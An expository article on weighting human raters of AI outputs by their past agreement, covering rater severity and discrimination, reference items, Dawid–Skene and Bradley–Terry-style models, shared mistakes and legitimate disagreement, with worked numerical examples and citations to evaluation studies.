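# Weighting human raters by past agreement when the evaluated model changes

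## Human raters, their scores and their records

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares the outputs of an AI system, called the *evaluated model*. Rater weighting means counting some raters' judgements more heavily than others', usually based on how well those raters judged in the past. Developers use raters' judgements to choose between models, and researchers also use them to check automatic judges against human opinion. The simple alternative to weighting is to count every rater's judgements equally.

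Weighting raters requires a record of their earlier work. By the time a rater has a long record, the developer has often replaced the model whose outputs they rated. The new model may fail in different ways, and a rater who reliably caught the old model's mistakes may miss the new ones.

### A round of evaluation

An evaluation round begins with a set of inputs, such as articles to summarise or sentences to translate, and each model's outputs for them. Human raters work slowly and cost money, so the organisers draw a sample of the outputs. Several raters score each sampled output, or pick the better of two. The organisers then combine the raters' scores for each output, average the results for each model, and rank the models.

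Most human evaluations are small. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. Among the papers that reported these figures, the median was three raters and 170 outputs. Yes/no judgements were the most common format (26%), just ahead of pairwise comparisons and rating scales. Only about 30% of the papers explained how they settled disagreements. Of those, 38% took a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores and 17% had the raters reach a consensus. Majority votes and plain averages give every rater equal weight.

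Machine translation has larger evaluation rounds, and researchers have studied them for longer. At WMT, a yearly conference with a translation competition, raters score each segment (generally a sentence) from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 round the organisers averaged scores over raters and then over segments. WMT (2026) planned to have humans rate every submitted system except obviously bad outliers, and to choose the sample dynamically. Some earlier rounds had used automatic metrics to choose which systems humans would rate.

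The choice of raters can change which system ranks first. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same Chinese–English translations on the same 0–6 scale. The crowd ranked the machine system THUNLP first of ten and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked that human translation second and THUNLP seventh. Some of the difference may be noise, because the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowd gave only one. Even so, a simple average over a mixed pool would have combined two quite different sets of judgments.

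### What a record measures

Evaluators can test a rater with *reference items*, outputs whose correct judgement they already know. Suppose three raters score four of these items from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means "acceptable".

| Output | Reference score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5.67 | 5.78 |
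| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2.67 | 2.44 |
| Mean | 5.00 | 5.50 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

Rater B is severe, giving every output two points less than it deserves. *Severity* is a rater's constant tendency to score higher or lower than others. B still orders and spaces the outputs correctly, and so has the best *discrimination* of the three raters, which is how well a rater's scores separate better outputs from worse ones. C hardly discriminates at all, with only one point between C's highest and lowest scores, compared with six points for the reference scores.

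Both traits appear in real data. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 168 images, and their mean labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. On average, two annotators gave an image the same label 58% of the time. In the English–German part of the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, the crowd's average scores for the ten systems fell within half a point of each other, while the professionals' spanned 1.8 points.

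*Past agreement* is how often a rater's earlier judgements matched reference answers or the judgements of other raters. If the scores are treated as yes/no verdicts, A matches the reference on all four items, B on three and C on two. Without reference answers, the evaluators could compare the raters with each other. A would then agree with the other two 62.5% of the time on average, B 50% and C 37.5%. Both methods rank the raters in the same order here, but the rankings can differ when most raters miss the same kind of flaw, because the one rater who sees it will agree least with the others.

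*Accuracy* is how often a rater's judgement matches the truth, which is what an evaluator would like to know. Past agreement estimates accuracy only if the reference answers are right, the items are numerous (four are far too few), and the items resemble the outputs the rater will judge next. Even then, a single agreement figure can combine different faults. B's only miss, on output 2, comes from severity alone, and adding two points to each of B's scores would make them match on all four outputs. Taking one point off each of C's scores would also produce four matches, but C's scores would still lie within one point of each other, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their spread.

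A *simple average* is the mean of the raters' scores with equal weight for each; for yes/no verdicts its counterpart is the simple majority. In a *weighted average* each rater's score counts in proportion to a weight, and the weights sum to one:

$$\bar{x} = \sum_r w_r x_r, \qquad \sum_r w_r = 1$$

The last column of the table weights each rater in proportion to their number of matches (4/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 2/9 for C). Under this crude rule, the best and worst outputs are 4.4 points apart, slightly more than the 4.0 under the simple average. The simple majority verdict is already right on all four items, so weighting cannot improve it.

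### One output or a whole model

Combined scores can be used to judge a single output or to compare models. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular answer contains a dangerous error needs the right verdict on that answer. A developer choosing between two models needs the right ranking, and can tolerate many wrong verdicts on single outputs if the errors even out. In the table, weighting changes all four output scores but leaves the mean at 4.67. This is partly a coincidence, because B's weight stays at one third and A and C have the same mean, but it shows that weighting can change the scores of single outputs without changing the average used to compare models.

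Translation data show the same gap. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators score every system's version of each of 181 documents, in two language pairs. They compared pairs of raters' rankings of the systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. For English–Chinese, the average was 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 over all the documents that both raters had scored. For English–German, it was 0.40 and 0.69. A record of document-by-document agreement would therefore have made the English–Chinese raters look weaker, although their overall rankings agreed better.

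Severity matters differently for the two purposes. Write a rater's score as the quality of the output minus the rater's severity, plus random error:

$$x_{rm} = q_m - s_r + e_{rm}$$

Here $q_m$ is the quality of model $m$'s outputs and $s_r$ is the severity of rater $r$. The weighted average for a model then contains the term $-\sum_r w_r s_r$. If the same raters score both models with the same weights, this term is identical for both and drops out of the difference. Equal weights on a fixed roster guarantee that. Unequal weights do no harm here either, as long as they stay put. If the weights change from $w$ for the old model to $w'$ for the new one, the comparison picks up an error of

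$$\sum_r (w_r - w'_r)\, s_r$$

If a new model's outputs are exactly as good as the old one's, and A, B and C give the same scores again, equal weights yield 4.67 for both models. But if the evaluators have since raised B's weight to 0.6 and cut A's and C's to 0.2 each, the new model gets 4.0 and seems to have become worse. If B has quit and A and C are weighted equally, it gets 5.5 and seems to have improved. Rater severity never cancels out when the evaluators compare a model with a fixed pass mark instead of a second model.

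Rosters change within a single round because busy raters rarely see every output. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) re-analysed 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 raters. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, and many had only one rater. The paper used the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each output and the severity of each rater together. In this model, the log-odds of a score over the next lower one equal the output's quality minus the difficulty of the criterion, the rater's severity and a threshold for that step of the scale. On raw averages, T5 led the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback, one of which had been scored by severe raters, overtook both T5 and the human-written reference summaries.

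That new order deserves some caution because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the equation to each source separately, and severities from separate fits are hard to compare. They could not estimate a version that included the source as a term, and they call the analysis a proof of concept. Still, the underlying worry is sound. If severity isn't modelled, a model with a lenient judge can outrank one with a strict judge, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the same reason for modelling it.

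Organisers can avoid much of the trouble through study design. Riley and colleagues simulated repeated studies from their data and found that assigning all systems' outputs for one document to the same rater roughly doubled the stability of the English–German ranking compared with unrestricted assignment. They define stability as the chance that a repeat study preserves the direction of every significant difference found in the first. They also recommend, more weakly, subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. This removes differences in severity between raters, but it can also remove real differences in quality if some raters saw mainly good systems and others mainly bad ones.

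### Weights and screening in practice

Some evaluation methods include explicit weights, though often as an option. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for deciding whether a language model may replace human annotators. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the language model agree with the remaining annotators. The researcher may use the language model if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a statistical test and an allowance for its lower cost.

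By default every annotator counts equally. In an appendix Calderon and colleagues add a quality score $Q_j$ for each annotator $j$, which may come from a qualification test or from the researchers' own judgement; an experienced dermatologist, for example, should count for more than an intern. For yes/no or categorical labels, the language model's agreement with the others on item $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{k \neq j} Q_k \,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) = h_k(x_i)\}}{\sum_{k \neq j} Q_k}$$

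where $f(x_i)$ is the language model's label, $h_k(x_i)$ is annotator $k$'s label, and the indicator equals 1 when they match. Suppose A, B and C from the table have quality scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and A is the one left out. On output 2 the language model answers "acceptable", which C accepts and B does not. With equal weights its agreement is 0.5; with quality scores it is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. The scores enter again at the end, when the researcher counts victories. A language model that beats B and C but not A wins against 67% of the annotators on a plain count and 56% on the weighted one.

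Each annotator $j$ has a single score, $Q_j$, that is the same for every item. The formula has no term for which model wrote the texts used to calculate that score.

Far more often, evaluators screen raters by testing them, turning away those who fail, and giving the rest equal weight. This is also a weighting scheme, in which rejected raters get a weight of zero. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), an evaluation of the feedback that language models give on creative writing, screened raters fairly strictly. Raters had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. After every batch, the researchers checked each rater's agreement with the others and time spent per story, and graded the work of outliers by hand. They discarded the annotations of raters who failed and had other people redo them, about 360 responses in all. Then they converted the answers to numbers between 0 and 1,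 with "somewhat" as 0.5, and took the plain average. *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of simulated questions to health chatbots, admitted only people who answered all four qualification questions correctly, and pooled their verdicts by majority vote.

Researchers have screened raters this way since the early work on training models to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers measured how often candidate raters agreed with them on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking model outputs. They applied soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on both tasks and weighed other criteria, so the final choice was partly subjective. A strict 75% cutoff on the record in the table would keep A and B and drop C. It would also lower the average score from 4.67 to 4.25, because B, a severe rater, would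 then have half the weight.

Dropping raters with poor records does not always help. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the source of the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analysed, researchers tried leaving out workers with lower agreement rates and found no benefit. They were training a reward model, a program that predicts human preferences, and such training can benefit from a large number of imperfect labels. The finding may not apply to an evaluator with only three raters. Many evaluators have no rater records to act on anyway. Mei and colleagues found data filtering in only 6% of papers and procedures to ensure annotation quality in 22%.

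The summarisation team also worried that its raters' standards might shift over time, so in most batches it included comparisons between summaries from an early baseline model and human-written ones. It tracked how often raters preferred one kind to the other, and the rate stayed roughly constant. This check looks for changes in the raters by keeping the kinds of text the same. Evaluators who reuse weights have a different problem, because the text changes even if the raters may be as careful as ever. They estimated the weights on an *old model* and need a verdict on a *new model*, for which no rater yet has a record. The weights *transfer* if they still improve on the simple average for the new model, and the question is when an evaluator can expect that.

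## How past agreement becomes a weight

To weight raters, an evaluator has to turn each rater's record into a number. The main methods compare the rater's answers with reference answers, compare them with other raters' answers, or use a statistical model that estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together.

### Testing raters on reference items

With reference items, the evaluator estimates a rater's accuracy as the share of items the rater gets right, and needs a rule to convert that share into a weight. The crude rule in the previous section made the weights proportional to the share, which gave A, B and C weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9.

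That rule gives weight even to raters who guess. A coin flip gets half of yes/no questions right on average, and C, who called all four outputs acceptable, still received 2/9 of the weight. Subtracting the 0.5 expected by chance from each rater's agreement rate leaves 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the weights become 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Other rules include the log-odds weights used for votes in small groups and Cooke's scores for experts who state probabilities.

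Even a hundred reference items give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. If a rater gets 80 of them right, the usual 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, and it is wider if the items are not independent, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Evaluators can guard against reading too much into a short record by adding imaginary items to it. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe a software package that starts every rater with the equivalent of eight past judgements, 60% of them correct. The package does this separately for each true category. If, for simplicity, we add the eight judgements only once to the four-item record, A's score falls from 1.00 to 0.73, B's falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and C's rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Weights in proportion to these scores are 0.38,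 0.33 and 0.29, which are close to equal. As real items accumulate, the imaginary ones matter less.

A rater's past agreement also depends on the mix of items. In one set of mammograms that Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) re-analysed in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, 27 of 155 women had cancer. A radiologist who never reported cancer would have been right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share correct among women with cancer and the share correct among women without it. That radiologist would score 50% on this measure. Similarly, most outputs that raters see from a good AI system have nothing wrong with them.

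### Comparing raters with each other

When there are no reference answers, evaluators can use the raters' agreement with one another instead. *RAVEL* (2026), an evaluation of language models' writing, hired 36 writing experts, had two of them score each text, and averaged the two scores with equal weight. For the data planned for release, it then asked the five experts who had agreed most with the others to re-check every annotation. That decision relies on the assumption that the raters who agree most are also the most accurate.

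Kurvers and colleagues worked out when this assumption holds for yes/no verdicts. Suppose $N$ raters judge the same outputs, rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ on each of them, and the raters err independently. Raters $i$ and $k$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$p_i p_k + (1-p_i)(1-p_k)$$

If rater $j$ takes the place of rater $i$, the probability of agreeing with $k$ changes by

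$$(p_j - p_i)(2p_k - 1)$$

A rater's mean agreement is the average over the other $N-1$ raters. The agreement between $i$ and $j$ themselves appears in both of their averages and cancels out, which leaves the $N-2$ remaining raters. If $\bar p$ is the mean accuracy of those raters, the expected gap in mean agreement between $j$ and $i$ is

$$(p_j - p_i)\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot(2\bar p - 1)$$

With five raters, the middle factor is 3/4. If $j$ is 10 percentage points more accurate than $i$, and the other three are right 70% of the time on average, $j$'s mean agreement is only 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.03, or 3 points, higher. If the others are right 40% of the time, the last factor is −0.2 and $j$'s agreement is 1.5 points *lower*, so the evaluator would give the better rater the smaller weight. If they are right exactly 50% of the time, agreement does not indicate accuracy.

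The middle factor also depends on the size of the panel. It drops to 1/2 with three raters and is zero with two, since two raters have the same rate of agreement with each other.

An evaluator cannot tell from the agreement figures whether the panel meets the one-half condition, because changing every accuracy $p$ to $1-p$ doesn't change the probability that any two raters agree. Five raters who are right 70% of the time agree just as often as five who are right 30% of the time. The evaluator needs some outside reason to believe that the raters are mostly right. Many tasks offer one, but the evaluator can be less sure that raters are mostly right about flaws that are difficult to spot.

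Kurvers and colleagues then looked at four datasets in which the right answers were known, and correlated each person's mean agreement with their accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Detecting melanoma in skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
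| Choosing the larger of two US cities | 99 participants | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The correlation between agreement and accuracy is strong in three datasets and moderate for mammograms. A further test measured agreement on up to 60 cases, selected the people who agreed most, and checked their accuracy on other cases. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to select people who did clearly better than average. However, both sets of cases came at random from the same collection, so these results do not cover a change in the kind of case, which a new model may bring.

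The correlation also came entirely from what the paper calls "kind" cases, which most people judged correctly. On "wicked" cases, which most people got wrong, people with high agreement were not more accurate. Selecting raters by agreement therefore improves performance on problems that the majority can already solve.

The formula assumes that everyone judges the same outputs. On crowdsourcing sites, most people do a small part of the work, so a rater's agreement depends on whom they overlap with. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, describe a reliable rater who shares items with five others, three of them very unreliable. Suppose the reliable rater and the other two are each right 90% of the time, and the three unreliable ones guess. The reliable rater's mean agreement is then 63%. A rater who is right only 70% of the time,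 but who shares items with five people who are right 90% of the time, reaches 66% and would get a larger weight.

Some evaluators correct agreement for chance before using it as a weight. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Swanson and colleagues weighted each rater by their average kappa with everyone who shared at least ten items with them. Passonneau and Carpenter note that kappa has a weakness when nearly all outputs belong to one category. If 95% of outputs are fine and two raters are each right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs, they agree on 82% of outputs but would agree on 76% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.25. Quite accurate raters can therefore look poor because the evaluated model rarely fails.

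Despite these problems, weighting by agreement has worked at least once for judging AI outputs. Swanson and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Chris Callison-Burch, who weighted crowd workers' judgements of translation quality by how often each worker agreed with the majority. The weighted votes of five workers came close to expert judgement.

### Error tables and unknown answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error, without reference answers. They had patient records in mind, where doctors may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. The model is still a standard method among evaluators and crowdsourcing researchers.

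The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a table of error rates. The entry $\theta_{r,k,l}$ is the probability that rater $r$ answers $l$ when the true category is $k$. A further set of numbers, $\pi_k$, gives the share of items that truly belong to each category. If the evaluator knew these tables, they could work out the probable category of every item. Write $z_i$ for the true category of item $i$ and $y_{ir}$ for rater $r$'s answer. Then

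$$P(z_i = k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_r \theta_{r,k,y_{ir}}$$

And if the evaluator knew the probable categories, they could fill in the tables by counting how often each rater gave each answer:

$$\theta_{r,k,l} = \frac{\sum_i P(z_i = k)\,\mathbf{1}\{y_{ir} = l\}}{\sum_i P(z_i = k)}$$

Neither is known at the start, so the algorithm begins with a guess, usually the raters' votes, and alternates between the two steps until the estimates barely change.

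Here is one round worked by hand, using the verdicts of raters A, B and C on the four outputs from the previous section, without the reference scores. The first two outputs are acceptable and the last two are not, but the algorithm does not use that information.

| Output | A | B | C | Share of "acceptable" votes | Estimate after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
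| 2 | yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The vote shares serve as the starting probabilities. They add up to 2.33 acceptable outputs and 1.67 unacceptable ones, so the estimated share of acceptable outputs is 2.33/4, or 0.58. Rater A accepted outputs 1 and 2, which together account for 1.67 of the 2.33 acceptable outputs. A's estimated chance of accepting an acceptable output is therefore 1.67/2.33, or 0.71. The same counting for the other entries gives:

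| Rater | Accepts an acceptable output | Rejects an unacceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 |

B's severity is now visible, since B never passes a bad output but rejects more than half of the good ones. C accepts everything. With these tables the algorithm goes back to the outputs. For output 2, which A and C accepted and B rejected, the two products are

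$$\text{acceptable: } 0.583 \times 0.714 \times 0.571 \times 1 = 0.238$$

$$\text{unacceptable: } 0.417 \times 0.2 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.083$$

Dividing the first by the sum of both gives 0.74. C's vote multiplied both lines by 1, so it had no effect. B's rejection counted for fairly little because B rejects many good outputs. Further rounds push outputs 3 and 4 towards zero and bring output 2 to a little above 0.8.

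In this model, the weight depends on which answer a rater gives, so a biased rater can still be useful. B agrees with the reference on fewer items than A, but an acceptance from B is excellent evidence that an output is good. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the model's estimate goes against the majority. Two mediocre raters choose category 1, a better rater chooses category 2, and only 20% of items belong to category 1. The model estimates the probability of category 1 at 0.11. The estimate is low in large part because category 1 is rare, but it would still be only 0.34 if both categories were equally common.

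Some evaluators want a single weight per rater that they can reuse in the next round. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. It averages the diagonal of each rater's table, which holds the rater's probability of being correct for each true category, and divides that average by the sum of the averages for the raters who voted for one side. The same calculation on the tables above gives A 0.38, B 0.36 and C 0.25. C gets a quarter of the weight, although the full model found C's votes worthless, because reducing each table to one number discards much of its useful information.

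Several entries in the example are also exactly 0 or 1, and four outputs are too few to justify that certainty. Pullin and colleagues report that the standard algorithm often produces such values, and they found them in Dawid and Skene's own results. They add the imaginary past judgements partly to remedy this.

Large tables need a lot of data. A five-point scale gives each rater a table with 25 cells, and a few hundred items leave most of those cells nearly empty. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, tested the effect of sample size with five AI judges, language models that score outputs in place of human raters. On 1,600 news summaries, the Dawid–Skene scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human scores, compared with 0.521 for the simple average. On random subsets of 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526, so nearly all of the gain disappeared. Estimation error has a large effect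 on whether weighting helps.

Ahn's alternative gives each judge one discrimination parameter and an ordered set of thresholds, which is 5 numbers instead of 25 on a five-point scale. The probability that judge $j$ gives output $i$ a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_j q_i - \beta_{jk}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the output, $\alpha_j$ is the judge's discrimination and $\beta_{jk}$ are the thresholds. A severe judge has high thresholds. Roughly speaking, a judge's weight grows with the square of $\alpha_j$, so the model corrects for severity without reducing a severe judge's weight. On the subsets of 50 summaries it reached 0.550. Nothing in the equation restricts it to AI judges, but Ahn's results are for AI judges only.

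Human raters vary enough in reliability for it to be worth estimating. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) used a dataset in which 4,048 crowd workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The researchers trained language models on labels like these while estimating each worker's reliability, and test accuracy was on average 2.9 points higher than with the best of the alternatives, which included majority votes and Dawid–Skene labels. But they built their pools from the workers with the highest and lowest agreement, so an ordinary pool would probably show a smaller gain.

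### Raters who compare two outputs

Many evaluations ask raters which of two outputs is better. Severity then cancels out, and discrimination is what remains to be estimated.

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of Elo ratings in chess. It gives each evaluated model a score $R$, and the probability that a rater prefers model $i$ to model $j$ depends on the difference $R_i - R_j$. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a parameter $\theta_k$ for rater $k$:

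$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_k (R_i - R_j)\big)$$

Suppose model $i$ leads by one point. A rater with $\theta = 2$ prefers it 88% of the time, a rater with $\theta = 0.5$ does so 62% of the time, and a rater with $\theta = 0$ flips a coin. A negative value means that the rater tends to prefer the worse model. The algorithm estimates the scores and the rater parameters together, by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. In that calculation each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to

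$$\theta_k \,(W - P)$$

where $W$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $P$ is the predicted probability of a win. The parameter $\theta_k$ therefore acts as the rater's weight.

Here, too, the votes alone don't establish whether the raters are mostly right. Multiplying every $R$ and every $\theta$ by −1 reverses the ranking without changing the predicted probabilities. When Liu and colleagues ran the method five times without any safeguard, two runs gave one order and three gave the reverse. They fixed the direction by requiring the $\theta$ values to sum to 1, on the assumption that most raters judge responsibly.

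Liu and colleagues used 4,321 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. The votes covered 20 models and came from the 42 visitors with at least 50 votes each. The mean squared error in predicting votes fell from 0.1238 with ordinary Elo ratings to 0.1208 with rater parameters, and the chance that the method ranks a random win above a random loss rose from 0.749 to 0.758. These gains are small, about the size of the margins reported with them. Because they measure how well the method predicts other votes, they do not show that the new ranking is closer to the truth.

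The method did much better against sabotage. When the researchers corrupted the votes of up to half of the raters, for example by reversing every win, its rankings changed only about 30% as much as those of methods that treat all raters alike. Nearly all the corrupted raters received negative values. This is good evidence that the method can catch people who click at random or vote maliciously, but they are easier to detect than honest raters who overlook a subtle error.

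Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use nearly the same equation for AI judges:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big), \qquad \gamma_k > 0$$

The scores $s_i$ add up to zero and the discrimination parameters $\gamma_k$ multiply to one. Because no $\gamma_k$ can be negative, the model allows for judges who are nearly useless but not for judges who are systematically wrong. The researchers had ten AI judges compare Chatbot Arena answers, then measured how closely the resulting rankings matched one fitted to human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 with the judge parameters and 0.9699 without them. For 20 models, three swaps between neighbours would produce a correlation of 0.9955. GPT-4 came first in the weighted ranking and third in the unweighted one.

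Another test used six weaker AI judges and two stronger ones. Estimating the judges' discrimination raised the rank correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference was the weighted model's own ranking from the full data, which favours the weighted method, so the comparison with human votes is better evidence. Xu and colleagues caution that $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly a judge responds to the ranking the model has estimated, and is "not a measure of objective correctness". They also assume that the judges err independently and that each judge has the same discrimination on every task.

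### Shared mistakes

All the methods that work without reference answers reward raters for agreeing, and raters can agree on a mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text where several annotators missed the same difficult names. Their agreement made the labels look better than they were.

Weighting raters by agreement can give the most accurate rater the least weight. Suppose five raters check 100 outputs. On 80 of them, each rater is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The other 20 contain a subtle reasoning error that one rater always catches and the other four always miss. Overall, the rater who catches it is right 92% of the time and the others 72%. But that rater's mean agreement with the other raters is 66%, while each of the others averages 81%. Weights proportional to agreement would therefore give the most accurate rater 17% of the total,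 compared with 20% under equal weighting. The Dawid–Skene algorithm would most likely do worse, because it would treat the four raters' shared verdict as correct and count the fifth rater's correct detections as false alarms.

The ranking in this example is wrong because the raters' errors are not independent, even though their average accuracy is well above one half and so meets the formula's condition. Kurvers and colleagues anticipated this problem and simulated groups in which members partly copied an opinion leader. Agreement still tracked accuracy in almost every case, and failed only when copying was at its maximum and there were few decisions. Their four real datasets also contained moderately correlated decisions. These results are a good answer to the general worry that raters resemble one another, but they don't cover the example above, because the simulations assumed the same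 degree of copying for all people and all cases. The researchers acknowledge that the link between agreement and accuracy can break when correlations differ between groups of people or kinds of cases.

Reference items are a more direct remedy. If the evaluator includes outputs with known reasoning errors, the fifth rater's advantage becomes obvious. But someone must find those errors first, so the reference items will not include flaws that nobody on the evaluator's staff can see. Kurvers and colleagues also mention a method by Drazen Prelec and others for wicked cases. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method favours the answer that is more popular than predicted. This can help when the informed minority knows that it is a minority.

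### Legitimate disagreement

Whether an answer contains a false date is a question of fact, but judgments about whether it is too blunt, funny, or fair to both sides of a political dispute may depend on the reader. A rater who disagrees with the rest on those judgments may not be mistaken.

Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone chooses it. The other 40 each pair a short answer with a thorough one, and seven raters always prefer the short answer while three always prefer the thorough one. On average, each of the seven agrees with the other raters 87% of the time, and each of the three 69%. Weighting votes in proportion to agreement would reduce the three raters' share of the vote from 30% to 25%, although all ten were equally careful. That reduction is modest, but a cutoff at 75% agreement would remove the three.

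Statistical models can hide this kind of division. Swanson and colleagues asked crowd workers whether replies in online debates were sarcastic, which people often disagree about. The workers split almost evenly on one reply, "And this is a bad thing?", with 52% hearing sarcasm. The Dawid–Skene model put the probability of sarcasm at 19%, a fairly confident "no". Across their data, neither this model nor kappa weights gave clearly better labels than a simple majority.

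Defenders of these models can answer that the "true" label need not be an objective fact. Huang and colleagues take this position, describing the hidden preference in their model as a statistical summary of conflicting judgements. Anthropologists have long used similar models to find what a culture holds to be correct, and they want to measure how close people are to that shared view. This is a sound reason to weight raters by agreement when the evaluator wants to know the prevailing view, but a weaker one when the evaluator wants to know which model people prefer, because raters then count for less the further they are from the majority.

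Ghiasvand and colleagues treat disagreement as unreliability because they aim to recover a reference answer. They contrast this with research that keeps disagreement as information. One such method predicts each annotator's answer separately, and another lets the user choose a "jury" with a particular mix of people.

The pattern of disagreement can help an evaluator decide which case they are dealing with. In the four datasets of Kurvers and colleagues, accurate people resembled one another, while inaccurate people were wrong in many different ways. The three raters who prefer thorough answers show a different pattern, agreeing with each other every time and with the majority 60% of the time. Such a group deserves a closer look before anyone lowers its weight. Its members may share a mistake or a taste, or they may be the only ones who have noticed something, and the evaluator cannot tell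 which from the agreement figures alone.

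## When a weighted average beats a simple average

Weighting is worthwhile only if the weighted average is closer to the truth than the simple average. This is easiest to analyse when the evaluated model stays the same, so the raters keep making the same kinds of errors at the same rate. Suppose also that the evaluator has corrected for severity, so each rater's errors average zero. A rater's *error variance* is then the average of their squared errors. A rater with a variance of 1 is typically off by about one point, and a rater with a variance of 4 by about two.

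### Independent errors

If rater $r$ has error variance $v_r$ and the raters err independently, the error variance of their weighted average is

$$\sum_r w_r^2\, v_r$$

To find the best weights, imagine moving a small amount of weight $\varepsilon$ from rater $s$ to rater $r$. The variance changes by about $2\varepsilon(w_r v_r - w_s v_s)$. Unless the bracket is zero, moving weight in one direction or the other lowers the variance. At the minimum, therefore, $w_r v_r$ is the same for every rater, and the weights are proportional to $1/v_r$:

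$$w_r = \frac{1/v_r}{\sum_s 1/v_s}, \qquad \text{minimum variance} = \frac{1}{\sum_s 1/v_s}$$

These are *inverse-variance weights*. They apply to numerical scores; for yes/no votes, the best weights depend on the log-odds that each voter is right.

If three raters have error variances of 1, 1 and 4, the simple average of their scores has a variance of (1 + 1 + 4)/9, or 0.67. Inverse-variance weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 reduce it to 0.44. If rater error were the only source of error, an evaluator using the simple average would need 150 outputs to measure a model's average quality as precisely as the weighted average does with 100.

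The weights don't have to be exact. Suppose three raters have independent errors with variances of 1, 1 and 4. A simple average of their ratings has a variance of 0.67, and the best weighted average has a variance of 0.44. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.48. Dropping the third rater and averaging the other two equally gives 0.50, which achieves three quarters of the possible reduction. If the third rater's variance is 1.5 instead of 4, the simple average has a variance only 4% higher than the best weighted average.

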